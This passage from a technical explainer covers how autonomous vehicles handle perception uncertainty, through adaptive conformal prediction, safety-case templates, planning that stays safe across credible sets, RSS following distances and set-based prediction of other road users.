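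They tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices. An ordinary conformal method with a 90% target failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year periods, stayed close to 90%. They showed results for four of the twelve shares, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, but reported that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

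The guarantee requires no assumption about the data at all. After *T* predictions, the share of misses satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \varepsilon\right| \leq \frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,\, 1-\varepsilon_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

For the values above, the right-hand side is 191/*T*, so over an hour of driving at ten frames a second, the miss rate lies within about half a percentage point of 5%. Over a single minute, the formula would allow more than a third of the frames to be misses. It doesn't guarantee coverage in any particular frame or at night. A useless method could satisfy it by reporting every possible speed in nineteen frames out of twenty and an empty set in the other. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one.

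The method is also awkward to use at the small miss rates that driving requires. With a target of 10⁻⁴ and the same γ, a single miss pushes the working rate below zero, so the method reports an infinite interval. Each success raises the rate by only 0.00005 percentage points, so the interval stays infinite for about 9,800 frames, or 16 minutes. During that time, the vehicle would have to act as if the car ahead could be travelling at any speed.

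Researchers have worked on both weaknesses. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, bounds the error over shorter periods. Their first paper had a similar result but required a shift of known size, a particular statistical model of the data and a predictor that is never retrained, and they write that none of these can reasonably be expected in practice. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the adaptive method to a robot with a learned world model and caps the size of the set so that it can't become infinite. The guarantee still concerns the fraction of time steps with a miss. Choosing the cap requires calibration runs that are exchangeable with the new run, so the method partly relies on the assumption that adaptive methods were meant to avoid.

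All these updates depend on checking whether the last set contained the true value. A stock market forecast can be checked the next day, but a vehicle never gets the exact speed of the car it was following. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists such gaps in feedback among the main challenges in robotics and extends the adaptive method to work with occasional feedback. A vehicle could get some feedback by comparing its estimates with better measurements taken later at close range, but mainly for objects it has detected.

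### Objects that never receive a set

If the detector misses a pedestrian, the software produces no set for her, so the miss does not count as a wrong set. Calibration usually leaves out such cases too, because a position error can be measured only for objects whose position the software has reported. Ries and colleagues, for example, calibrated on detected objects, so their guarantees, like most guarantees for boxes and speeds, apply only to objects the software detects.

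Missed detections can lower coverage substantially. Salay and colleagues tested PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar scans, and found that it missed the car in 5.2% of frames with a car directly ahead. If each remaining detection came with a set that had 95% coverage, the sets would contain the car's true state in about 90% of frames (0.948 × 0.95). Even if the sets were always right, the figure would be 94.8%, still below 95%.

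To cover missed objects, a designer has to either bound the rate of missed detections separately and add that bound to ε, or calibrate claims about free space instead of claims about objects. Both methods require a count of the objects that the software missed. The fleet's own records don't contain these objects, so human labellers or another sensor must find them, though they may also miss some, such as a child hidden behind a hedge.

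### The safety case

A manufacturer doesn't have to show that perception is right 99.99% of the time. It has to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Salay and colleagues found that existing safety cases made claims about the vehicle, such as a limit on crashes per million miles, and claims about the detector, such as the share of traffic lights it identifies, without showing how one follows from the other. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, connects the two. For each dangerous scenario *i*, it multiplies three probabilities:

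$$P(\text{crash}) \leq r + \sum_i P(\text{scenario}_i) \cdot P(\text{error pattern}_i \mid \text{scenario}_i) \cdot P(\text{crash} \mid \text{both})$$

The remainder *r* covers scenarios nobody has analysed. Only the middle factor depends much on the perception software, so engineers who retrain a detector have to remeasure that factor but can keep the structure of the argument.

Salay and colleagues analysed one scenario, in which a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h in a small city approaches a stopped car. The vehicle's tracking software drops an object after missing it in nine consecutive frames. Five more frames without braking can then make a crash unavoidable, so the dangerous pattern is at least 14 missed frames during an approach of at most 55 frames.

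They estimated the chance of this pattern from the miss rate per frame, separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones with more than ten objects nearby.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the limit is about one dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches. If the vehicle meets a stopped car at every intersection, or every 500 m, and every dangerous pattern ends in a crash, the limit is one crash per 5,000 km. Fränzle and Hein estimate that human drivers travel considerably more than a million kilometres between accidents with injuries.

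This figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and much of it reflects missing data. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for almost nine tenths of the limit because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. More test drives would lower the limit without any change to the software.

The calculation also treats missed frames as independent, but this error understates the danger. Salay and colleagues concede that the assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame. Suppose the detector misses one car in 1,000 in every frame. The average miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of the test, but at least one approach in 1,000 is dangerous, ten times the limit they calculated.

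The same template applies to credible sets. An error in a frame means that the set leaves out the true state in a way that permits a dangerous action, and ε limits how often this happens. The argument still needs a separate claim about missed detections and a justified assumption about how errors in successive frames are related.

### Standards and regulation

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. It complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that a detector that finds too few obstacles falls under ISO 21448. Developers have to identify hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk, find the conditions that trigger errors (such as bad weather or an object of unusual appearance) and estimate how likely harm is. They test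 known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for problems once the vehicles are on the road. Czarnecki and Kuwajima criticize the standard for lacking the concepts to specify dangerous sequences of errors, a gap their method addresses.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles, including their training and test data and the safety argument based on the test results. Neither document prescribes a miss rate for perception, so the developer has to derive one from the risk criteria, as in the template.

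Regulators tend to set requirements for the vehicle or for its sensor range. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m for systems limited to 60 km/h. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion and allows manufacturers to justify others. At ten frames a second, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is about one death per 360 billion frames.

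## Acting safely for every state in the set

A planner that receives a credible set instead of a single state needs a way to turn the set into permitted actions. Salay and colleagues propose a cautious rule: the vehicle may do only what would be safe in every world that the set covers. For an imprecise model *S*, the permitted actions are the intersection

$$\text{Safe}(S) = \bigcap_{s \in S} \text{Safe}(s)$$

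where *s* ∈ *S* means that *S* covers *s*. If *S* covers only one state, this is the ordinary Safe(*s*). Adding states to *S* can remove actions but never adds any.

### The following distance with two uncertain inputs

Suppose the ego vehicle is again travelling at exactly 30 m/s. Its perception system measures a gap of 108 m to the lead car and a lead-car speed of 30 m/s, with standard deviations of 1 m and 1 m/s. The table shows whether the ego vehicle may hold its speed.

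| What the planner receives | Shortest gap | Slowest lead car | Distance required | May it hold its speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single values | 108 m | 30 m/s | 102.75 m | yes |
| 68% intervals | 107 m | 29 m/s | 106.4 m | yes |
| 95% intervals | 106 m | 28 m/s | 110 m | no |
| 95% intervals, object may be stationary | 106 m | 0 m/s | 159 m | no |

The first three rows use the same measurements and differ only in confidence. At 68%, the ego vehicle passes the test by about half a metre, and at 95% it fails by 4 m. The result changes from pass to fail at about 74%, where each interval extends 1.12 standard deviations from its measured value.

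In the third row, the ego vehicle has to start braking within its response time, but slowing from 30 to 29.5 m/s is enough to bring the required distance below 106 m. In the fourth row, if the object is stationary and 106 m away, even braking immediately at 4 m/s² doesn't stop the vehicle in time, because it needs 112.5 m. If the vehicle holds its speed for the one-second response time, it then has to brake at 5.9 m/s². A planner that has to allow for a stationary object should have started slowing when the object was 159 m away.

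### The argument and its premises

The rule comes with a guarantee, which rests on a short argument:

1. With probability at least 1 − ε, *S* covers the true state.
2. For every state *s*, the actions in Safe(*s*) really are safe when the state is *s*.
3. The planner picks an action from Safe(*S*).
4. Therefore the action is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

Safe(*S*) is the intersection of the sets Safe(*s*) for all *s* in *S*, so whenever *S* covers the true state, every action in Safe(*S*) is safe in that state. The probability is a lower bound because an action in Safe(*S*) can still be safe when *S* misses the true state.

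The guarantee covers all the actions in Safe(*S*) at once, so the planner can compare thousands of paths and take the fastest without weakening the guarantee. If each path instead came with its own 95% estimate of being safe, a planner searching for the fastest path would tend to pick one whose risk the software had underestimated.

Planning research often assumes that the sets contain the true state as often as claimed. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), which describes a safety filter for robots, makes its analysis conditional on the perceived safe region already allowing for sensing errors. This division of labour is reasonable, but any weakness in the coverage claim also weakens the claim that the actions are safe. If the sets contain the true state in 95% of scenes on average, the actions are also safe only on average.

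The 95% guarantee is an average over all decisions, so the error rate can be much higher among decisions that permit overtaking. Suppose the sets permit overtaking in one decision out of ten. Overtaking can look safe because a set wrongly leaves out an oncoming car, so in the worst case all the misses occur in those decisions. Half of the permitted overtaking manoeuvres would then be unsafe, even though 95% of all decisions would be safe.

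Using the sets can also undermine their calibration. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply the intersection rule to sets from conformal prediction. Their program is a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. They aimed to guarantee that each permitted action is safe with probability 1 − ε but did not prove it, because the shield changes which situations the system gets into. In their model, the calibration data come from a system that chooses its actions at random without a shield. A car could have the same problem if engineers calibrated its camera at gaps of around 80 m and the planner then kept a gap of 110 m, where the camera is less accurate. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

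In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each true state. How often the software mistakes a standing pedestrian for a walking one does not depend on how often the vehicle meets standing pedestrians. The error rates can still change, for instance in fog.

Even with perfect perception, the premise that Safe(*s*) is correct can fail, because it depends on the driving rule. Hasuo proves that the following-distance rule prevents collisions, but only if the lead car brakes no harder than the assumed limit. He excludes a comet bringing it to a sudden halt. Koopman and colleagues list more ordinary exceptions. The lead car may have better tyres or brakes than the rule assumes, and the ego vehicle's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. These assumptions matter at least as much as the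 measured speed. With both cars at 30 m/s, a lead car that brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8 raises the required distance from 102.75 m to 109 m. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² but the ego vehicle manages only 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance is 121 m.

A designer can deal with such doubts by adding the uncertain quantities to the world model. If the model represents the ego vehicle's braking rate as an interval, the planner has to be safe for every rate in it. The driving rule then makes fewer assumptions, but someone has to estimate the interval and justify the confidence placed in it.

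An action is in Safe(*s*) if the vehicle can still avoid a collision afterwards by responding properly, which requires noticing that it has to respond. The guarantee that Scarbro and colleagues aimed for assumes perfect perception after the current step, which they describe as the best case. It therefore means that a safe continuation exists, but the vehicle may still fail to find it.

Finally, the planner has to pick an action from the intersection, so the software must be able to compute the intersection, and the intersection must contain at least one action. The vehicle then has to carry out that action. Scarbro and colleagues allow for failures to do so by giving each command a small chance of moving the vehicle in a different direction, for instance because of wind.

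### Finding the worst state

An interval contains infinitely many speeds, but the planner doesn't have to check them all. In the following-distance rule, a faster lead car always reduces the required distance, and a longer gap always makes it easier to keep that distance. Mathematicians call such a rule monotone, because changing an input in one direction never makes the situation first better and then worse. For intervals of gaps *g* and speeds *v*, the worst state is the shortest gap combined with the slowest lead car:

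$$\text{Safe}\big([g_{\min},\, g_{\max}] \times [v_{\min},\, v_{\max}]\big) = \text{Safe}(g_{\min},\, v_{\min})$$

The decision uses only the lower end of each interval. The two dangerous errors, a gap below 106 m and a speed below 28 m/s, each have a probability of 2.5%, so the chance of either is at most 5%. The decision therefore has 95% confidence, even though both intervals may contain the true values in only 90% of cases.

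A designer who overlooked this and required 95% confidence for both complete intervals together would have to widen each to 97.5%. The ego vehicle would then need a measured gap of just over 113 m to hold its speed, instead of 112 m.

The designer can accept a still shorter measured gap by putting one bound on the margin, which is the actual gap minus the required distance. The 112 m figure protects against the shortest gap and the slowest lead car occurring together, which is rare. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, a measured gap of 109 m gives 95% confidence that the margin is positive. At the measured 108 m, the chance of a negative margin is about 8%. The risk threshold of Bernhard and colleagues works this way.

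The worst-case value of a quantity can differ between rules. Suppose the ego vehicle is planning a lane change and its speed is known only to be between 29 and 31 m/s. To keep its distance from the car ahead, it has to assume a speed of 31 m/s, but to keep its distance from the car coming up behind in the new lane, it has to assume 29 m/s. The software can still check each rule at its own worst-case value without being more cautious than necessary, because a permitted action has to satisfy every rule in every state anyway.

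Checking only the ends of a credible interval fails for rules that aren't monotone. Suppose the ego vehicle will occupy a crossing from 3 to 4 seconds from now. A cyclist is 12 m from the vehicle's lane and has to ride 17 m to clear it. At a steady speed *v*, she is in the lane from 12/*v* to 17/*v* seconds. She crosses safely behind the vehicle at 3 m/s or less and safely ahead of it at 5.7 m/s or more, but they collide at speeds in between. If the credible interval is 2 to 7 m/s, both ends are safe, so a planner that checked only the ends would wrongly enter the crossing.

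One solution is to start from the action instead of the state. For the action of driving on, the software calculates which speeds would lead to a collision, here 3 to 5.7 m/s, and checks whether the credible set contains any of them:

$$a \in \text{Safe}(S) \iff S \cap \{\, s : a \notin \text{Safe}(s) \,\} = \emptyset$$

The interval from 2 to 7 m/s overlaps with the dangerous range, so the vehicle has to give way. If the perception system can report "up to 2.5 m/s or at least 6 m/s", there is no overlap and the vehicle may continue.

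More complicated rules may have no formula for the dangerous states. The software can then test a grid of speeds, but a dangerous speed could lie between two grid points. To rule this out, it needs a limit on how much the safety margin can change with speed. If the margin changes by at most 4 m for each 1 m/s and the grid points are 0.5 m/s apart, every speed is within 0.25 m/s of a grid point, so its margin differs by at most 1 m from the margin there. An action that passes with 1 m to spare at every grid point is therefore safe at the speeds in between.

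The software can also replace a complicated set with a larger, simpler one. Scarbro and Mangal do this for sets of probability distributions, because the number of corners to check can grow exponentially as observations come in. They enclose each set in a simpler shape and find its worst point by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear limits. The larger set's worst point is at least as bad as the original's, so the approximation can only remove actions from those allowed. They also tried sampling points from the set, which can handle larger problems, but they don't claim the same guarantee because the samples may leave out the worst point.

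A list of classes is the easiest case, because the software can check every class. The system that Scarbro and colleagues tested distinguishes 15 states, so one decision takes at most 15 lookups. A precomputed table of the permitted actions for every possible set would need 32,767 entries, and each additional state would about double that number. Scarbro and colleagues note that it can be more efficient to compute the intersection of the permitted actions during operation, only for the sets that occur.

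### When no action is safe in every state

Sometimes no action is safe for every state in the set. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when its perception system detects something 16 m ahead that is either a pedestrian or a shadow. Another car is following 10 m behind at the same speed. Both cars can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes one second to react. The table shows what happens if the ego vehicle acts immediately and the pedestrian, if there is one, stays still.

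| Ego vehicle's action | If it is a pedestrian | If it is a shadow |
|---|---|---|
| continues | hits her at 15 m/s | no collision |
| brakes at 5.9 m/s² | hits her at 6 m/s | no collision |
| brakes at 8 m/s² | stops before her, but the car behind hits it at 8 m/s | the car behind hits it at 8 m/s |

At 5.9 m/s² the driver behind can only just stop in time, and braking hard enough to save the pedestrian causes a collision from behind. (The table leaves aside how far that collision would push the ego vehicle forward.)

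Why the intersection is empty depends on which collisions the rule counts. If it counts them all, no action is safe when there is a pedestrian, so the intersection would be empty even with perfect perception. The vehicle got into this position by driving too fast for the distance behind it. If the rule instead excuses a collision from behind when the ego vehicle had a good reason to brake, hard braking is safe for a pedestrian, and driving on or slowing gently is safe for a shadow. Each possibility then has a safe action, but no action is safe for both, so better perception would solve the problem.

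RSS avoids the empty intersection by assigning responsibility. As Koopman and colleagues explain, it presumes the follower is responsible for keeping a safe distance. Hard braking therefore satisfies the following-distance rule in both columns, and the planner can choose it. Hasuo writes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the RSS principles. This helps settle who is liable, but the people in both cars are still in a collision at 8 m/s. A vehicle that brakes hard for every shadow could cause many such collisions without breaking the rule. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a ghost pedestrian that causes a "false and dangerous braking maneuver".

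RSS also requires a vehicle to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. This principle alone doesn't settle the case in the table, because applying it requires a judgment about whether the ego vehicle or the tailgating driver is responsible for causing the collision from behind.

A fallback manoeuvre is another option. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another reading, going straight on, halting or alerting a human operator. Another reading might reveal that the object is a shadow. At full braking the ego vehicle needs 14.1 m of the 16 m available, so it can wait 0.13 seconds, enough for one more frame at ten frames a second. A human operator can't respond that quickly, and halting is one of the actions that lead to a collision. A fallback has to be available before the vehicle needs it. At 10 m/s, for example, the 10 m gap would have been just enough for the driver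 behind, and hard braking would have avoided a collision in both cases.

If the vehicle has no safe option left, it can choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires a scale for comparing harms. If the scale is impact speed alone, braking at 5.9 m/s² is best, because its worst outcome is a collision at 6 m/s. But that collision is with a pedestrian, who has no seat belt or crumple zone, so a scale based on injuries would probably favour hard braking, whose worst outcome is a collision at 8 m/s between two cars. This method also ignores how likely each possibility is, so as long as "pedestrian" is in the set, it makes no difference whether its probability is 50% or 1%.

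Scarbro and colleagues use a related method to choose among permitted actions, taking the one with the smallest maximum probability of failure across the predicted states. Some earlier shields used a relative standard, comparing each action with the safest one available, but Scarbro and colleagues decided against this for their shield. A shield with a relative standard always permits something, but even the safest action may be entirely unsafe. A vehicle that picks the least bad action should therefore record that the 1 − ε guarantee no longer applies.

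Their case study shows how the confidence level affects how often the intersection is empty. In simulation, a small wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position and heading from camera images, and the robot could go left, right or straight on. A run failed if the robot moved too far from the line or turned too far, and the robot got stuck if no action was safe for every predicted state. They used the network's measured error rates to calculate the probability of each outcome over up to 30 steps.

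Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% made failures less likely, but the sets grew and the robot got stuck more often. The robot was more likely to complete the run at 95% than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's best estimate, but less likely to at the higher levels, because the ordinary shield always permitted at least one action and so never left the robot stuck. Some of the reduction in failures came from the robot getting stuck before it could fail. A stuck robot may be able to stop and wait on a taxiway, but a car on a motorway often can't.

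### Worst cases that hold only with some probability

Koopman and colleagues object to putting a bound on a quantity when the bound is only probably true. They write that this "simply buries the problem". RSS is attractive because it offers a proof, but the proof holds only if its inputs are correct. When a planner uses 28 m/s as the lead car's lowest possible speed, the formula returns 110 m, which looks like a proven safe distance even though the car's true speed may be lower. They also reject feeding whole probability distributions through the formula, because that could lose much of the benefit of having a proof.

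One proposal is to divide the conditions in which the ego vehicle may drive into many small regions, called micro-ODDs (from "operational design domain"). Each region has strict limits on quantities such as the braking rates of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, and within those limits engineers can prove that a certain following distance is safe. In one example, both cars travel at 25 m/s and the lead car brakes at no more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The ego vehicle needs 40.5 m on a good surface, where it can brake at 0.6 g or more, but 695 m on ice, where it might manage only 0.05 g. It uses weather data, maps and its own sensors to decide which region it is in, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether it has picked the right one.

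Proponents of micro-ODDs admit that the approach might seem like "just shuffling uncertainty around". A micro-ODD does resemble a credible set, since it is a set of possible conditions and the probability that the real conditions lie outside it plays the role of ε. If the objection rules out relying on a speed interval that has 95% confidence, it also rules out relying on a micro-ODD that the vehicle has picked with 95% confidence. Micro-ODDs do have a practical advantage, because engineers define them beforehand and can test the worst case of each one on a track. A perception system that computes new intervals in every frame doesn't provide such a fixed list of tests.

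Defenders of credible sets can reply that designers disclose the remaining risk by reporting ε. Salay and colleagues treat the confidence as a safety parameter, which designers can raise to whatever level they need if they accept slower progress. A designer who writes "the lead car travels at no less than 28 m/s" without the 95% hides the remaining risk, and reporting the 95% with every decision avoids this. However, disclosing the risk doesn't show that it is acceptable.

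The reply is less satisfactory when harms differ in severity, because ε counts all misses equally. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps a gap of exactly 110 m, based on a lowest speed of 28 m/s for the lead car. If the lead car is travelling at 27 m/s, the gap is 3.4 m too short, and in the worst case the ego vehicle hits it at about 5 m/s. If the object is stationary, the gap is 49 m too short, and the ego vehicle hits it at about 20 m/s, or 71 km/h. Both count as misses, and a miss rate of 5% doesn't show how many are as severe as the second.

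A designer can respond by setting a different miss rate for each level of harm. For example, the vehicle might have to avoid any collision with 95% confidence, and any collision faster than 5 m/s with 99.99% confidence. If the gap is known exactly and the speed error is normally distributed, a one-sided bound gives 108.75 m for the first requirement and 112.7 m for the second. The requirement on serious collisions therefore determines the distance the vehicle has to keep in this example, because it gives the longer one.

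Czarnecki's perception requirements take a similar approach. The system must detect whether something is in the lane and measure its distance to within 5 cm, with a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁹, all the time within its intended driving conditions. For telling a moving vehicle from a static object, the permitted miss rate is 10⁻⁴, and the system has to achieve this only 90% of the time. When it can't, the planner can still stop because it has the obstruction's presence and distance.

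Hoss and colleagues describe a way to measure severity directly, which they take from earlier work by Salay and others. The "incurred severity" of a perception error is the worst harm that could result from the planner's action, minus the worst harm that could result from the action it would have taken with correct perception. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist has a positive incurred severity if the planner passes cyclists less cautiously than pedestrians. The original case study covered only classification errors, and calculating the overall risk would also require knowing how often each kind of scene occurs.

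Setting a separate miss rate ε for each harm makes the trade-off between harms explicit, but the worst harms then need the smallest ε, and that is where evidence is hardest to collect. Czarnecki's slides conclude that machine learning could not yet be assured to the level that collision avoidance requires, and they recommend using machine learning to anticipate risks further ahead.

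## Carrying the set forward in time

An action chosen now commits the vehicle for several seconds, so the planner also needs to know where other road users could move in that time. The RSS distance formula contains one such prediction, in which the lead car brakes as hard as it can until it stops. That is enough for keeping a following distance, but a vehicle turning across oncoming traffic or changing lanes needs a prediction of everywhere the other cars could go.

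### How fast a set grows

The reachable set contains every state that a road user could be in at a later time *t*. Let *S* be the credible set now and *U* the set of accelerations and steering movements available to the driver. Then

$$R(t) = \{\, x(t) : x(0) \in S,\; u(\tau) \in U \text{ for all } 0 \leq \tau \leq t \,\}$$

where *x*(*t*) is the state that results from starting at *x*(0) and applying the inputs *u*. The driver may change the input at any moment. If *S* covers the true state and the driver stays within *U*, the true state lies in *R*(*t*) at every later time. The miss rate ε of the starting set therefore applies once to the whole prediction and doesn't add up from one predicted moment to the next. The chance that the driver does something outside *U* comes on top of it.

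Suppose the perception system knows a car's position along the road to within 1 m and its speed to within 2 m/s of 30 m/s. The driver may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The rear edge of the position interval belongs to a car that starts furthest back, drives slowest and brakes fully, and the front edge to one that does the opposite:

$$[\,-1 + 28t - 4t^2,\;\; 1 + 32t + 1.5t^2\,]$$

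| Time | Position interval | Width | Width due to measurement error | Width due to unknown behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | −1 to 1 m | 2 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 23 to 34.5 m | 11.5 m | 6 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 39 to 71 m | 32 m | 10 m | 22 m |
| 3 s | 47 to 110.5 m | 63.5 m | 14 m | 49.5 m |

After *t* seconds, measurement error contributes 2 + 4*t* metres to the width of the interval, and the driver's unknown behaviour contributes 5.5*t*² metres. Behaviour becomes the larger part after 1.07 seconds. Even perfect sensors would leave an interval of 49.5 m after three seconds. To narrow the interval for longer predictions, engineers have to find tighter limits on what the driver will do.

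The software has to include even obvious limits, such as the fact that braking can't make a car reverse. The slowest car in the example stops after 3.5 seconds, but the formula for the rear edge then has it rolling backwards. After five seconds the formula gives a width of 159.5 m, but the width is only 150.5 m if the car stays stopped.

### Limits on what road users may do

Matthias Althoff, Markus Koschi, Christian Pek and others at the Technical University of Munich have developed this kind of prediction for whole traffic scenes. Koschi and Althoff describe it in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (2021). For each road user, the software starts from the states that fit the measurements, applies limits on movement, and calculates the occupancy, the part of the road that the road user's body could touch at a given time. The ego vehicle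 may drive anywhere it doesn't overlap an occupancy.

Physical limits alone are too loose to plan with. If tyres allow 8 m/s² in any direction, then after *t* seconds a car can be up to 4*t*² metres from where it would have been at constant velocity, or 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. Two cars 2 m wide, each in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, pass each other with 1.5 m between them. An oncoming car could close that gap in 0.6 seconds, so a planner that had to allow for this couldn't use a two-way road.

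The software therefore also assumes that road users obey certain traffic rules. It assumes that an oncoming driver stays on the correct side of the road, drives no faster than the speed limit plus some margin, and doesn't reverse in a traffic lane. When the software observes a driver breaking one of these rules, it stops applying that rule to that driver, and the driver's occupancy grows. The software can compute a separate occupancy for each limit and then intersect them, as in set-membership estimation.

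The software has to compute occupancies over whole stretches of time. A 5 m car at 30 m/s travels 15 m in half a second, so occupancies computed only every half second would leave out 10 m of road between one position and the next. If the class is uncertain, the occupancy has to be the union over all classes in the set, because an object classed as "pedestrian or cyclist" could step across the road or ride along it.

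A prediction based on physical limits alone would contain whatever the other driver does, but adding traffic rules restricts it to what the driver may lawfully do. If an oncoming driver falls asleep and drifts across the centre line, the prediction doesn't cover that motion until the software detects the violation. The resulting guarantee is close to the aim of RSS, that the ego vehicle shouldn't cause a collision.

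### A stopping manoeuvre that always exists

Reachable sets grow so quickly that a planner can't keep clear of them for long. In the example above, a car following at the same speed would enter the lead car's predicted occupancy within a few seconds unless it left a large gap, so the planner needs a point where it can stop predicting.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) solve this in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* by requiring every plan to end in safety. Their software checks the output of an ordinary planner, in a cycle:

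1. The ordinary planner proposes a path.
2. The software predicts the occupancies of all other road users.
3. It takes the first short part of the proposed path and looks for a fallback that continues from there and brings the vehicle to a safe state, such as standing still in its own lane.
4. If the first part and the fallback both stay clear of all the occupancies, the vehicle drives the first part.
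5. If they don't, the vehicle carries out the fallback that it verified in the previous cycle.

The vehicle always has a verified fallback, by induction. It has one at the start, when it is parked. Each cycle either produces a new fallback or uses the old one, which is still safe because the earlier prediction covered everything other road users could lawfully do in the meantime. The prediction only has to extend until the vehicle reaches the safe state. The vehicle must also stop somewhere it can safely wait, which rules out places such as a level crossing.

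Checking a specific plan can also be less cautious than applying a general rule. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s behind a lead car at 28 to 32 m/s. It plans to hold its speed for half a second and then brake at 4 m/s², unless the next cycle produces a new plan. It would cover 15 + 112.5 = 127.5 m before stopping, and the lead car would cover at least 49 m, so a gap of 78.5 m is enough. The RSS rule required 110 m because it allows for the ego vehicle accelerating for a full second before it brakes, whereas here the braking is already scheduled.

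Pek and colleagues tested the software on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The vehicle executed only safe paths, even when the ordinary planner had no information about other road users. This condition was demanding for the fallback because the planner kept proposing paths that would hit them. But recorded road users don't react to the ego vehicle, so these tests don't measure how human drivers respond to a car that falls back on braking.

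### Road users that might be hidden

The hidden area behind a parked van also needs a starting set. Koschi and Althoff add possible unseen road users to the scene and predict their occupancies along with those of the visible ones. The unseen road users may be anywhere in the hidden area and travelling at any permitted speed.

Such a set translates directly into a speed limit for the ego vehicle. On a road with a bend, the set contains a stationary obstacle just out of sight. If the vehicle sees 40 m ahead, takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², it has to satisfy

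$$v + \frac{v^2}{8} \leq 40$$

which permits 14.3 m/s, or 52 km/h. On a single-track road the set also contains an oncoming car. If both drivers follow the same rule, each has half the distance to stop in, and the permitted speed falls to 9.3 m/s, or 33 km/h.

For a pedestrian who may step out from in front of a parked van, the calculation depends mostly on sideways distance. Let *T* be the time she needs to get from the van's edge, where she first becomes visible, to the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle reacts after 0.3 s and brakes at 8 m/s². If it is closer than *vT* when she appears, its front passes before she arrives. (This excludes her walking into its side.) If it is further away, it has to stop. The hardest case is a distance just over *vT*, which requires

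$$0.3v + \frac{v^2}{16} \leq vT, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \leq 16\,(T - 0.3)$$

If she walks at up to 2 m/s and the vehicle passes 1 m from the van, *T* is 0.5 s and the vehicle may drive at only 3.2 m/s, or 11.5 km/h. If the vehicle leaves 2 m, *T* is 1 s and it may drive at 11.2 m/s, or 40 km/h. A child running at 3 m/s covers the 2 m in two thirds of a second, which lowers the permitted speed to 21 km/h.

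Earlier observations can limit where a pedestrian might be in a hidden area. If the ego vehicle could see the area behind the van one second ago and nobody was there, a pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s can now be at most 2 m inside that area. This is the prediction step of set-membership estimation, applied to hypothetical pedestrians.

### Why interval predictions can blow up

Set-based prediction assumes that each driver might do anything lawful, whatever the ego vehicle does. Real drivers mostly react to the cars around them, and a planner that ignores this may wait at a roundabout for a gap that other drivers would have made for it. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, narrow the sets by assuming that drivers follow a known model with unknown parameters. Each modelled driver accelerates towards a target speed and slows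 down behind other cars, and the parameters determine how strongly the driver does each. Other drivers slow down for the ego vehicle too, so the prediction depends on its plan.

They represent the reachable set by its interval hull, the smallest box that contains it. Computing the hull step by step can go badly wrong. Suppose a driver's speed is within 2 m/s of his target, and he corrects half of the difference each second. If *x* is the difference, then

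$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,x_t$$

The true interval halves every second, starting from ±2 m/s. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms on the right as independent, so its first step gives [−2, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−3, 3] instead of [−1, 1]. After five seconds, the true interval is ±0.06 m/s and the computed one is ±15.2 m/s. This is the dependency problem again, but here each step multiplies the error from the previous one.

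The earlier example of the growing position interval didn't have this problem, because a higher speed or acceleration always put the car further forward. The ends of the computed interval therefore belonged to movements that a real car could make. The problem arises when an increase in one quantity tends to reduce that quantity or another one, as happens when a driver corrects mistakes.

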